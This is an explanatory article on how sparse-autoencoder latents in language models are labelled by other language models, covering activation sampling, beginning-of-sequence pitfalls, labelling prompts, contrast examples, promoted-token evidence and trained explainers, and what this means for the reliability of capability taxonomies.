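# Labelling sparse-autoencoder latents with a language model, and how reliable the resulting capability taxonomies are

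## What are the latents, and why does a language model label them?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each word, it computes thousands of numbers that no engineer chose or named. Interpretability researchers often try to work out what these numbers represent by training a small second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break them up into many separate units called latents. They find the documents on which each latent is most active and ask another language model what those documents have in common. The answer becomes the latent's label. The researchers then sort the labels into categories, often named after abilities such as "instruction following" or "code generation". The number of latents in each category serves as a rough inventory of what the model can do, or of how two models differ. An error at any step carries through to the final count.

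### Activation vectors, and the trouble with neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers, the list is 3,584 numbers long. The vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about mortgages because earlier layers have mixed in information from the surrounding words.

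The layers also contain neurons, units that each produce one number per token. Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a set that no short description fits.

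The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. This works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, so that few interfere with each other. Superposition is still a hypothesis and may not be the full explanation. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training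 reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two situations, even without superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector

If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, then the job is to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two simple operations. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

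The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and each latent has one column of W_dec, which is a direction in the space of activation vectors. If only three latents are active for a token, with activations of 4.1, 2.0 and 0.7, the rebuilt vector is b_dec plus 4.1 times the first latent's direction, 2.0 times the second's and 0.7 times the third's.

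That so few are active is the result of deliberate pressure. With more latents than numbers in the vector, an autoencoder could rebuild its input perfectly well by using all of them at once, and would separate nothing. So the training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations multiplied by λ, a weight the researchers choose. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ loses information from the vector, while a low λ leaves too many latents active for anyone to interpret. Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

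*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B that expand the 3,584 numbers into from 16,384 to about a million latents, with 262,144 among the sizes between. The main release holds more than 30 million latents across over 400 autoencoders, though many of these latents probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar range of sizes for the later Gemma 3 models.

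Many papers call these units features. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent", to distinguish what the autoencoder learned from the concepts that the language model may or may not represent. The distinction matters for counting because the set of latents depends on the autoencoder's settings as well as on the language model. Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary (the usual word for an autoencoder's whole set of directions) from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, without changing the language model. The number of latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, went from one to three to many more.

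Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced a variant that can compare models, called the crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads from several places at once, such as several layers of one model or the same layer of two models. In the two-model version, the encoder adds up contributions from both activation vectors to produce one shared list f, and two separate decoders rebuild each model's vector from it. Every latent therefore has one activation but two directions, one per model. A latent is shared if its two directions have similar lengths, and specific to one model if the other model's direction has a length near zero.

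### Why the labels come from a language model

Neither term of the training loss measures what a latent means. The trained autoencoder's latents are numbered but have no descriptions, so someone has to write descriptions for them.

People can label latents by hand, but it is slow. Bricken and colleagues had one team member score latents and neurons without knowing which was which, using text sampled from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. But the exercise covered only 162 latents and neurons together. At five minutes per latent, one person working full-time would need about eight months to label a dictionary of 16,384 latents, about eleven years for one of 262,144, and over a thousand years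 for all of *Gemma Scope*.

Language models make it practical to label latents in large numbers. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost of labelling a million latents at $200. Their pipeline uses language models in two roles. The explainer is given texts on which a latent is active and writes the label. The scorer is given the label, but not the latent's activations, and predicts which texts activate the latent. In one of their examples, the label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The scorer should predict that the latent is active on a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and inactive on one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The same language model can fill both roles, but it is useful to distinguish them because a bad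 result can come from a poor label or from a scorer that misapplied a good one.

Researchers began using language models to label the internals of other models months before they applied the method to sparse autoencoders. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to test each label by simulating the neuron's activity from it. The team, which worked at OpenAI, reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. In the same month, *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023) used ChatGPT to annotate groups of words that had similar internal representations in older models such as BERT. Its motivation was similar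 to OpenAI's, since earlier work had relied on annotated corpora or on people, which limited both its scale and what it could interpret.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe in one line, whether a person or a model writes the description. In autumn 2023, two papers applied the method to sparse-autoencoder latents instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that latents scored higher than neurons on OpenAI's automated scores, and Bricken and colleagues found the same using Claude as both explainer and scorer. Labelling latents has been standard in sparse-autoencoder work since then. Feldhus and Kopf's survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), lists explainers from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families.

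### One latent, from documents to capability claim

Suppose latent 7,041 in a dictionary of 16,384 is most active on four documents: a recipe for flatbread, the assembly guide for a bookshelf, a laboratory protocol for staining cells, and a chatbot's answer about how to reset a router. Given these documents, the explainer generates the label "numbered step-by-step instructions". A language model with a list of categories then files the label under "instruction following". A researcher publishes a table showing 60 latents under that heading for a new model and 40 for its predecessor, and concludes that the new model is better at following instructions.

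Each link is plausible but could be wrong. Latent 7,041 might be active on any numeral that opens a line, including the clause numbers in a lease. A second annotator might accept the label but file it under "formatting" or "procedural knowledge". And even if the latent is active on text that contains instructions, that doesn't show that the model follows them.

So there are three questions here, and evidence on one does not settle the others:

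- Does the label describe when the latent is active?
- Would another annotator choose the same category?
- Does the category say anything about what the model can do?

The question about a second annotator concerns reliability, which is whether repeating the procedure gives the same answer, possibly with a different annotator, prompt, explainer or sample of documents. The other two questions concern validity, which is whether the answer is true of the latent in one case and of the model in the other. A procedure with poor reliability cannot have good validity, because two conflicting answers about the same latent cannot both be right. But a perfectly reliable procedure may still give wrong answers, as when ten annotators all file latent 7,041 under "instruction following" and it belongs elsewhere.

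Evidence on the reliability of these labels is mixed. Feldhus and Kopf warn that descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and the choice of explainer, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) identifies pipeline choices as the main source of variance in label scores. But for *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new training method for sparse autoencoders, three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's labelling and scoring on 30 latents. The model and the annotators agreed on 97.3% of predictions, and their scores correlated at 0.74. This is evidence that a language model can stand in for a person at this task, though the sample is small. The result doesn't show whether the categories are reliable, because the annotators never assigned any.

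*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) drew a useful early distinction between two ways to test a label's validity, and applied both to GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The observational test checks whether the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept in the label, and on no others. The intervention test checks whether changing the neuron's activity changes how the model handles that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates on the observational test, and the neurons had little of the causal effect that the labels implied.

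A label can also describe the input correctly without identifying the neuron's or latent's function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that has no simple description in terms of input but, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation. An explainer given only input texts would have trouble labelling this latent.

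An autoencoder can find describable latents even in a network that has no abilities. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the latents were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file". The label "the word 'file'" would be accurate for such a latent, but it would reflect the input text rather than anything the network had learned. The latents from the intact model were richer. The team also put them to a harder test by holding a latent at a high value, and the model's output then matched their interpretation of that latent.

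## How are the most strongly activating documents collected?

The explainer's only information about a latent is the texts it receives, so the choice of texts limits what the label can be. Collecting them is mostly bookkeeping and doesn't require a language model to judge anything, but the choices involved can change the label or leave the latent without one.

### From corpus to excerpts

A typical run goes like this:

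1. Choose a corpus. Paulo and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text.
2. Cut the corpus into sequences of fixed length (256 tokens in their case) and put a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker for the start of a text, in front of each one.
3. Run the language model on every sequence and record each token's activation vector at the chosen layer.
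4. Put each vector through the autoencoder's encoder to get the activation of every latent on every token.
5. Discard the values at special tokens, such as the beginning-of-sequence token, padding, and the markers that separate turns in a chat.
6. For each latent, reduce each document to one number, usually its highest or its mean activation.
7. Sort the documents by that number, remove duplicates, and keep the highest N.
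8. Crop each document to a window around its most active token, highlight the active tokens, and pass the result to the explainer.

Encoding 10 million tokens with a dictionary of 131,072 latents yields about 1.3 trillion activation values, nearly all of them zero. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues used, fewer than 60 latents are active on any token, so at most 600 million values need to be stored.

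The choice between highest and mean activation can change which documents are collected. Suppose two documents have 1,000 tokens each. In one, the latent reaches 12 on a single word and is inactive everywhere else. In the other, it reaches 3 on 300 words. The first document ranks higher by maximum activation (12 against 3), but the second ranks higher by mean activation (0.9 against 0.012). Ranking by the maximum finds texts where the latent is strongly active on at least one word, and it favours long documents because they have more chances to contain such a word. Ranking by the mean finds texts that activate the latent throughout, but it can miss relevant documents when a latent is strongly active only once per document, for instance on the word that opens a refusal.

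Duplicate documents can also ruin a label. Web corpora contain many copies of the same licence, cookie notice or press release. If 12 of the top 20 documents are copies of one software licence, the explainer will probably describe that licence.

Window lengths vary a good deal, but the explainer often receives only a sentence or less of each "top-activating document". Paulo and colleagues gave it 32-token excerpts in which the active tokens could appear anywhere. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the excerpts on Neuronpedia, a website that stores activations and labels for public autoencoders. The excerpts for a GPT-2 small autoencoder were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the most active token was exactly in the centre. Some newer Neuronpedia runs for a Gemma model use 127-token excerpts, in which the most active token can appear anywhere.

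### The beginning-of-sequence token

Leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token is an easy mistake that can greatly change latent activations. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 with the token and 0.082 without it.

The cause is that language models give the first token in the input a far larger activation vector than the rest. This is normally the beginning-of-sequence token. Without it, the first real word comes first, and in Chen's data that word's vector was 29.4 times as long as the median vector for the other words. The word accounted for a median 84% of the autoencoder's total activation. A ranking based on such values would mostly reflect which word opened each excerpt, and the error might not be visible in the final list of documents.

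The Gemma autoencoders were not trained on activations at the beginning-of-sequence token, so their latents' values there are meaningless, and Paulo and colleagues discarded them. The safe approach is therefore to keep the token in the model's input but exclude its position from the ranking.

### Top documents or a spread of documents?

Keeping the highest N documents is the common default. The alternatives draw from the whole range of activation. A researcher can pick at random from all documents on which the latent is active, or sort them by activation, divide the ranking into ten equal parts (deciles), and take the same number from each. A further option is to draw documents in proportion to activation, so that document i, with activation a_i, has probability

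p_i = a_i / Σ a_j

of being the next one drawn.

Latent 7,041, the invented example with the label "numbered step-by-step instructions", shows how much this can matter. Suppose it is active on 1,000 documents in the corpus. On 100 of them, all numbered instructions, its activation peaks at about 9. On 300 it peaks at about 5, and these are other numbered lists, such as the clauses of a lease, chart rankings and exam questions. On the remaining 600 it peaks at about 1, and a line merely opens with a digit, as in a date or a price. Total activation is 100 × 9 + 300 × 5 + 600 × 1 = 3,000, so under proportional sampling the instructions have a 900 in 3,000 chance of supplying each document. A sample of 20 would contain, on average:

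| Sampling scheme | Numbered instructions | Other numbered lists | Lines opening with a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Random from all active documents | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Two from each decile | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| In proportion to activation | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Even a good explainer that sees only the top 20 documents will label the latent "numbered step-by-step instructions", which puts it under "instruction following". If the explainer sees documents from the middle of the range instead, the label becomes "numbered lists" and the category is probably "formatting". The narrower label fits the top 20 but is wrong for 900 of the 1,000 documents. Using the top 40 or 80 would not help, because the top 100 are all instructions.

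Random and decile sampling give the same mix on average, but the mix varies less from draw to draw with deciles. A random draw of 20 includes none of the instructions about one time in eight.

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples for more than 500 latents. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote labels from the most strongly activating (top) examples, from random examples, and from examples spread across activation quantiles. They tested each label on 100 excerpts where the latent was active, ten from each activation decile, and 100 where it was not. In the detection test, a scorer uses the label to pick out the active excerpts. Median accuracy was 0.74 for labels from random or quantile samples and 0.72 for labels from top examples. In the fuzzing test, the scorer judges whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the latent. The medians were 0.76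 for random samples, 0.77 for quantile samples and 0.73 for top examples. Labels assigned at random scored about 0.51 on both tests.

These gaps are much smaller than the differences between latents. Even under quantile sampling, the middle half of latents ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 on fuzzing. The test also favours the broader sampling schemes, because it takes its active excerpts evenly from all ten deciles. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, made the same point in July 2024 about an earlier comparison on GPT-2 latents, saying that labels should score higher when the examples used to write them resemble the examples in the test. On a third measure, which uses a small text-embedding model to compare the label with the excerpt, top examples did best, at 0.70 against 0.68 for quantile samples and 0.66 for random ones.

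Individual labels can change more than the averages show. When the explainer received only top examples, it labelled one latent in Gemma 2 9B as buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Random examples also included Civil War buffs and *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, and the label widened to cover enthusiasts and the TV show. Detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The wider label is probably still wrong, because the random examples also included "rebuffs", "buffet" and the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, which suggests that the latent responds to the letters "buff" rather than to any concept.

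For another latent, the top examples led to a better label than random ones. The explainer wrote a clear label about food and leftovers from the top examples, which scored 0.89 on detection. Its label from random examples was a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

So neither scheme is reliable by itself. EleutherAI found that weak activations, which make up much of a random sample, tend to be less related to the concept a latent seems to represent, particularly in smaller dictionaries. Sampling in proportion to activation seems a reasonable compromise, but Paulo and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. EleutherAI did try a mixture, with 20 examples from the top 200 and 20 from the whole range. For a capability taxonomy, it would take little extra effort to label each latent twice, once using top activations and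 once using middle ones, and to treat any latent whose category changes as unresolved.

The number of examples matters less. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, median fuzzing accuracy was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.76 with 40, and 0.75 with 60.

### What the corpus leaves out

No sampling scheme can recover documents that the corpus doesn't contain, and their absence can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the activations of a neuron in BERT, an older language model, can look as though they stand for one simple concept when they encode something far more complex.

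Such a neuron appears to encode different things depending on the corpus its top sentences come from. A researcher who uses only one corpus can find a clear pattern and have no reason to suspect others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activation space and to the fact that any ordinary corpus covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. If sentences with similar meanings lie close together in that space, the sentences farthest along a given direction can come from one small region of the corpus and resemble one another, even if the direction as a whole encodes nothing so simple. The illusion also appeared for linear combinations of neurons, which is a concern for labelling sparse-autoencoder latents because each latent is computed from such a combination. However, the paper predates these autoencoders, and the illusion may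 be weaker for latents than for BERT's neurons because training pushes each latent to be active on few inputs.

Which latents get a label also depends on the corpus. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested randomly drawn latents for Pythia-160M, a small open model, on 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four corpora. Of the 300 latents, 258 were active on at least one example from the Pile, a mixed collection that includes web pages, books and code. On Wikipedia, 215 were active, and only 190 were active in all four corpora.

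Requiring more examples per latent excludes many more latents. For Apertus-8B, a larger open model, 264 latents had at least one active example in some corpus, but only 130 had at least ten, a loss of 51%. For Pythia-160M, the same requirement reduced the number from 258 to 143. Ten examples is a modest requirement, but with a corpus this small (320,000 tokens), it excludes about half of the latents that a pipeline could otherwise have labelled.

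More latents activate when the text sample is larger or more closely resembles the autoencoder's training data. With their 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in a 131,072-latent Gemma 2 9B autoencoder were never active. When they switched to the Pile, which they considered closer to the training data, the figure fell to 1%, a difference of about 18,000 latents. They also found that only 5% of latents were never active when they used sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of 256.

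The missing latents are unlikely to be a random sample. A corpus with little source code gives latents for programming fewer chances to become active, so a table of capabilities built on it will undercount "code generation" however good the labels are. A published count per category needs the corpus, its size and the minimum number of examples beside it. (Changing the corpus, or just redrawing the examples, also moves the scores that labels receive.)

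### Token, window or passage?

A category such as "instruction following" describes a whole document or exchange, but an ordinary latent has a separate activation on every token, and some latents have no document-level description. EleutherAI looked for these by placing a token that activates a latent among 19 random tokens. If the latent is still active on most of these scrambled sentences, its activation doesn't depend on the surrounding text. In GPT-2, a substantial share of latents in the early layers met this criterion. The top 20 documents for such a latent may be mostly recipes because recipes contain the word that activates it, and the latent doesn't belong in any capability category.

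Longer excerpts might help the explainer describe latents that depend on context, but when Paulo and colleagues doubled the length from 32 to 64 tokens, median detection accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.70. They expected their pipeline to give poor descriptions of latents that track long stretches of text, and left those latents for later work. Longer excerpts also mean that fewer examples fit in the prompt, unless the explainer is a more capable and more expensive model.

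*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the autoencoder instead. Its autoencoder takes the average activation vector of a chunk, a continuous stretch of 32 to 512 tokens, and produces one set of latent activations for the whole chunk. Encoding each token first and averaging afterwards can give a different result. Suppose that, before the encoder replaces negative numbers with zero, a latent's values on four tokens are 8, −4, −4 and −4. Encoding first gives 8, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2, while averaging first gives −1, which becomes 0. A single strong token is therefore enough to activate the latent when encoding comes first, but the other tokens can cancel it out when averaging comes first.

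The team trained several such autoencoders on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and compared them with token-level autoencoders trained on the same billion tokens. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each autoencoder and gave a judge ten strongly activating texts per latent, each from a different document. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the ten texts shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. 34.8% of latents counted as high-level in the version that reconstructs the chunk's own average, compared with 17.2% in a standard token-level autoencoder.

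Chunk-level and token-level latents differed most on backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. Token-level latents for backtracking often depend on the word "wait". Wang and colleagues rewrote passages to remove such cue words but keep the change of plan. Their chunk-level latent still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the token-level latents detected under 5%. But when the cue words were left in, a token-level autoencoder had the best detection rate across the kinds of reasoning they tested.

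These results cover one layer of one model, and even in the better dictionary about two-thirds of the latents failed the test for a high-level concept. They are still directly relevant to document-level categories, because most public dictionaries, including *Gemma Scope*, work token by token. Averaging a token-level dictionary's activations over a passage seems to recover only part of the benefit. Wang and colleagues averaged activations this way to match passages from the same document that shared few words. The best token-level autoencoder ranked the right passage in the top five 64.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a chunk-level autoencoder trained to predict the neighbouring passage.

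## How does a language model turn the documents into a label?

Labelling usually takes one call to a language model per latent. Researchers paste the collected documents into a prompt, add instructions, and use the short phrase the model returns as the label. The label depends a good deal on how the prompt presents the documents.

### A labelling prompt, piece by piece

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the latents of an autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B to analyse collections of text, for example to find out how one chatbot's answers differ from another's. The autoencoder came with labels, but where these might be poor, the team generated new ones with a prompt that the paper prints in full. For each latent, the explainer gets ten documents on which the latent is active and ten on which it is not.

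In the active documents, double angle brackets surround every token where the latent's activation is above zero. OpenAI's original pipeline for neurons put each token on its own line, followed by its activation. EleutherAI switched to brackets, with an option to leave tokens unbracketed if their activation is low compared with the highest in the excerpt. That option helps with latents that are weakly active on most words, since bracketing nearly everything gives the explainer very little information. Brackets also hide differences in strength, so in Jiang and colleagues' prompt, a token with an activation of 0.1 looks the same as one with an activation of 9.

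The instructions then tell the explainer to read the text before the bracketed tokens as well as the tokens themselves, because these models process text from left to right and a latent's activation on a token can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The brackets often mark only the end of a pattern. For example, if a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the brackets surround "stop" but not the word before it. The instructions also tell the explainer to ignore the special token that ends a text, even if it is in brackets.

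The explainer must name the most specific and concise property that the active documents have and the inactive ones lack, preferably a single property rather than a list. It must answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, with a short label and a one-sentence description such as "This document discusses X".

This output format has no field for reporting that the documents have nothing in common. The human annotator in Bricken and colleagues' study could give a neuron a score of 0, but this explainer must label every latent, coherent or not. The phrase "This document" also makes the label describe a whole text, even when the latent is active on only a few tokens. That suits Jiang and colleagues, who represent each document by the highest activation of each latent. It is riskier in a capability taxonomy, because a latent for the word "step" could be labelled as if it responded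 to documents about procedures.

### Over-broad labels and contrast examples

The inactive documents are there to catch labels that are too broad. In EleutherAI's example of the latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" fits every active document, so only an inactive document, such as one that mentions a bus stop, would expose the mistake.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report two Neuronpedia labels that went wrong in this way. They checked each label by having a language model write a text to fit it and then measuring the latent's activation on that text.

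GPT-5 had labelled one latent in Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". A sentence about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it to the finance team did not activate the latent at all. A sentence listing film titles such as *She Hates Paris* produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records. "Hates" is indeed a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", which is why the label looked right. (The film-title sentence doesn't show whether the latent needs a title or just the word.)

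The other latent, in Gemma 2 9B, had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". An instruction about adding a button to an HTML page gave an activation of 0. A sentence about Dart, a programming language used for mobile and web apps, gave 135.54, well above the highest value on record, 80.59. This error might not matter for a broad category such as "code generation", since the original label and a corrected one would both belong there. But the error about verbs could move a latent from "grammar" to "film and entertainment".

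Contrast examples would probably have shown that the label about verbs was too broad. Almost any page of English contains a verb like "checks" or "signs", so ten random inactive documents would include several such verbs. Random documents are much less useful for testing a label that is only slightly too broad. If "stop" occurs in one inactive document in 500, the chance that at least one of ten contains it is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰, or about 2%. The Dart latent has the same problem, because most random web pages contain no code.

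Inactive documents provide a better contrast when they resemble the active ones. EleutherAI proposed finding such documents through neighbouring latents, which have similar directions in the autoencoder, though it did so to test labels rather than write them. For the Dart latent, a neighbour might be active on JavaScript. Taking all the documents from one subject area has a similar effect. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses latents to predict the results of clinical trials, shows its explainer six active and six inactive passages from trial protocols. A label like "medical research" would fit both groups, which encourages the explainer to find a narrower one.

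Contrast examples don't correct a label that is too narrow. If the explainer sees only the top documents for latent 7,041, the label "numbered step-by-step instructions" still separates them perfectly from ten random inactive documents. Telling the explainer to be as specific as possible makes this problem worse. Jiang and colleagues reduce the risk by choosing active documents at random rather than from the top.

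### Adding the tokens that a latent promotes

Besides the texts, EleutherAI tried giving the explainer the activation strength of the marked tokens, worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and a list of the tokens that the latent makes the model more likely to produce next. None of these additions significantly raised scores for latents from GPT-2 or Llama 3 8B. Step-by-step reasoning tended to make labels vaguer because the explainer focused on irrelevant details. The explainer was a compressed version of Llama 3 70B, and EleutherAI suspected that its size and compression were partly responsible, so the result may not hold for current models.

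For some latents, though, the list of promoted tokens is the only useful clue. One latent in a small Pythia model was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation, and Llama found no pattern in them. Its promoted tokens were "her", "she", "herself" and variants, and Llama revised the label to mention female pronouns.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this kind of evidence on a larger scale. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, needs no documents. A language model's last step is to rescale its activation vector and multiply it by a table of weights W_U, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. VocabProj does the same to the latent's direction v:

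w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The explainer gets the 50 tokens with the highest entries in w, which the latent promotes, and the 50 with the lowest, which it suppresses. The other method, TokenChange, holds the latent at a high value while the model processes 32 short random texts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

GPT-4o mini wrote labels from each kind of evidence for thousands of latents in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. The team then tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, each generated with a different latent held at a high value, and had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

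Labels from activating documents did better on the input test, and labels from promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that combined the evidence did best, and for Gemma 2 they beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

The gain on the input test seems to conflict with EleutherAI's finding that extra information did not help. Longer labels may partly explain this. The input test uses the highest activation on any token in a sentence, so a label that mentions more things has more chances to produce a sentence with one activating word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise this possibility when they compare longer and shorter labels. The gain on the output test is easier to accept, because concise labels seemed to do better on that test.

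They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 *Gemma Scope* latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in another 23% the promoted tokens indicated a more general version of the same concept. In the remaining 36%, the labels described different aspects of the latent. Sometimes these aspects were related. For example, one latent is active on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A taxonomy built from activating documents would probably put this latent under business, while one built from promoted tokens would probably put it under conflict.

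Promoted tokens can also help with latents that no document in the corpus activates. The team took 1,850 latents in Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as inactive, and built prompts from their promoted and suppressed tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the latents from autoencoders trained on the model's main activation vector, but only 9.1% of the latents from autoencoders trained on the output of its MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a beginning-of-sequence token and one other token, so they show that a latent can be active, but not that it has any role in ordinary text.

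The approach can describe only what vocabulary tokens can express. A latent that tracks position in a text, for example, has no characteristic words to promote.

A latent may need more than one label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the best results on the output test by joining a latent's separate labels end to end. When they had a language model merge the labels into one summary, all the scores were worse. If a latent has two unrelated uses, a summary is likely to be either vague or wrong about one of them. Jiang and colleagues' prompt discourages lists, and a single phrase is easier to sort into a category, but keeping both labels would at least show whoever sorts the latents that two categories are possible.

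### Testing labels before choosing one

In all of these methods, the explainer gets no feedback on its label. The simplest way to use feedback is to write several labels and keep the best. Transluce, a research organisation, did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, choosing the label that best predicted each neuron's activations. On Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, these labels passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for labels written once. The selection improved only how well the labels predicted activations, and promoted tokens still gave better results on the output test.

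He and colleagues go further and train the explainer on such feedback. Their system, SAEExplainer, takes the latent's direction in place of documents. It adds the direction to the explainer's own activations at a placeholder word in the prompt, scaled to match their size. The explainer starts as an instruction-tuned version of the model under study, and training has three stages:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce existing Neuronpedia labels.
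2. It writes several labels for each of a new set of latents. Another language model writes texts to fit each label, and the label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training then favours the best label over one that sounds plausible but scores lower.
3. The improved explainer writes a fresh set of labels, and the second stage runs again.

For one latent in Llama 3.1 8B, the label after the first stage was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written to fit it activated the latent. After the last stage, the label covered shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, as well as ships' cancellation and fate. All of the texts written to fit this label activated the latent.

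He and colleagues call this measure generative accuracy. The table gives it as a percentage for two layers of each of three models. The first three columns are for Neuronpedia labels written by different explainers, and GPT-4o mini is the site's default explainer.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer A | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
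| Gemma 2 9B, layer B | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer A | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer B | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer A | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer B | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer, the trained explainer, scores highest in every row. But for the two smaller models, most of the improvement over the default labels comes from replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which adds 19 to 22 points without any training. SAEExplainer adds another 3 to 6. Training contributes more than the change of explainer only for Gemma 2 27B. Even the best labels fail about half the time or more in most rows.

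SAEExplainer also has an advantage on this measure, because its training rewards labels whose texts activate the latent. The reward depends on the highest activation, so a label can get a high reward even if it describes only one strong trigger and omits everything else that activates the latent. For latent 7,041, "numbered step-by-step instructions" would probably get a higher reward than the more accurate "numbered lists".

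He et al. measured how often latents with very different directions received similar labels, a result that depends less on the reward. Across 2,000 latents from Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. For example, the default labels for two unrelated latents were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer labelled one as page-styling elements and the other as code for filling and migrating databases. Vague labels like the default ones can make a category look fuller than it is.

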